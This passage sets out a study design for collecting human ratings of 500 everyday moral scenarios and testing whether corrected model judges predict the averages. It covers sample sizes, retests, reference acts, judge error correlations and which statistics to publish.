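Researchers can test for narrowing by asking for an overall rating before the criteria, then predicting that rating from the answers to the criteria. If the part they can't predict is random, it should change when people rate the case again. If the same people depart from the prediction in the same direction a week later, either the criteria leave out something that matters to them or those people use the overall scale differently. Comparing cases can separate these explanations, because a habit of choosing high numbers should affect a person's overall ratings in every case.

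### A plan for 500 scenarios

Suppose a team wants to know how adults in one country would rate 500 everyday moral scenarios from −4 to +4, and whether model judges can predict the averages. The plan below assumes that one person's rating has a reliability of 0.3 and that ratings of a typical scenario have a standard deviation of 2 points. The team should check both assumptions in a small pilot.

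Twenty people per scenario would be reasonable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of their ratings would have a reliability of 0.90. Its standard error would be 2 ÷ √20, or 0.45 points, and halving that would take 80 people per scenario. The team can recruit 250 people and give each person 40 randomly chosen scenarios in random order.

Everyone should also rate the same ten reference acts, so that the team can estimate how severely each person rates. Most of these acts should be about as serious as the scenarios, such as taking a colleague's milk, reading someone's diary or stealing a bicycle. Including a good deed and a murder would show people the full range. The team should show all ten acts, from mildest to worst, before anyone starts rating, because people distinguish less between two wrongs when they judge the greater one first. It shouldn't show scores with the acts, because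 people might copy them, which would hide how severely they rate on their own.

Before collecting any ratings, the team should pick 100 scenarios at random for a retest. Choosing only the most disputed scenarios would make people look less stable than they are on the full set. A week after the first session, each person again rates the ten reference acts and whichever of the 100 scenarios they saw the first time, about eight on average. If nobody drops out, this gives 2,000 repeated ratings of scenarios. The whole plan requires 17,000 human ratings, or about 94 hours of work at 20 seconds each.

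Model ratings are cheap, so three to five judges of differing capability can each score all 500 scenarios three times in each of two wordings. The team can use the 100 retest scenarios to correct the judges' severity and estimate their error correlations, for which Hossain and colleagues needed about the same number of trusted labels. The team should then test the corrected judges on the other 400 scenarios. Sampling error in the human averages, with a variance of 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, is included in every judge's measured error and makes the judges look more alike. The team should therefore subtract 0.2 from the error variances and covariances before calculating the correlations.

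The team should publish several figures, not just one reliability coefficient:

| What to publish | Details |
|---|---|
| Absolute agreement between people | ICC for one rating and for the average of 20, leaving out the reference acts, whose wide range would inflate it |
| Stability after a week | Retest correlation, average change in points, and the share of ratings that crossed zero |
| Spread | The number of people who chose each rating, for every scenario |
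| Judges compared with people | Average distance in points and absolute-agreement ICC, before and after the severity correction |
| Independence of the judges | Average error correlation and effective number |
| Results by group | Averages with confidence intervals, for groups chosen in advance |

Twenty people per scenario are too few to compare groups on individual scenarios. If half are under 40 and half are older, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.9 points, so only gaps of about 1.8 points or more would be statistically significant. Even if the groups had identical views, about 25 of the 500 scenarios would show a significant gap by chance. The team would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap on one scenario. With 250 people in total, the team can compare the groups' averages over many scenarios of the same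 kind, such as all those about privacy.
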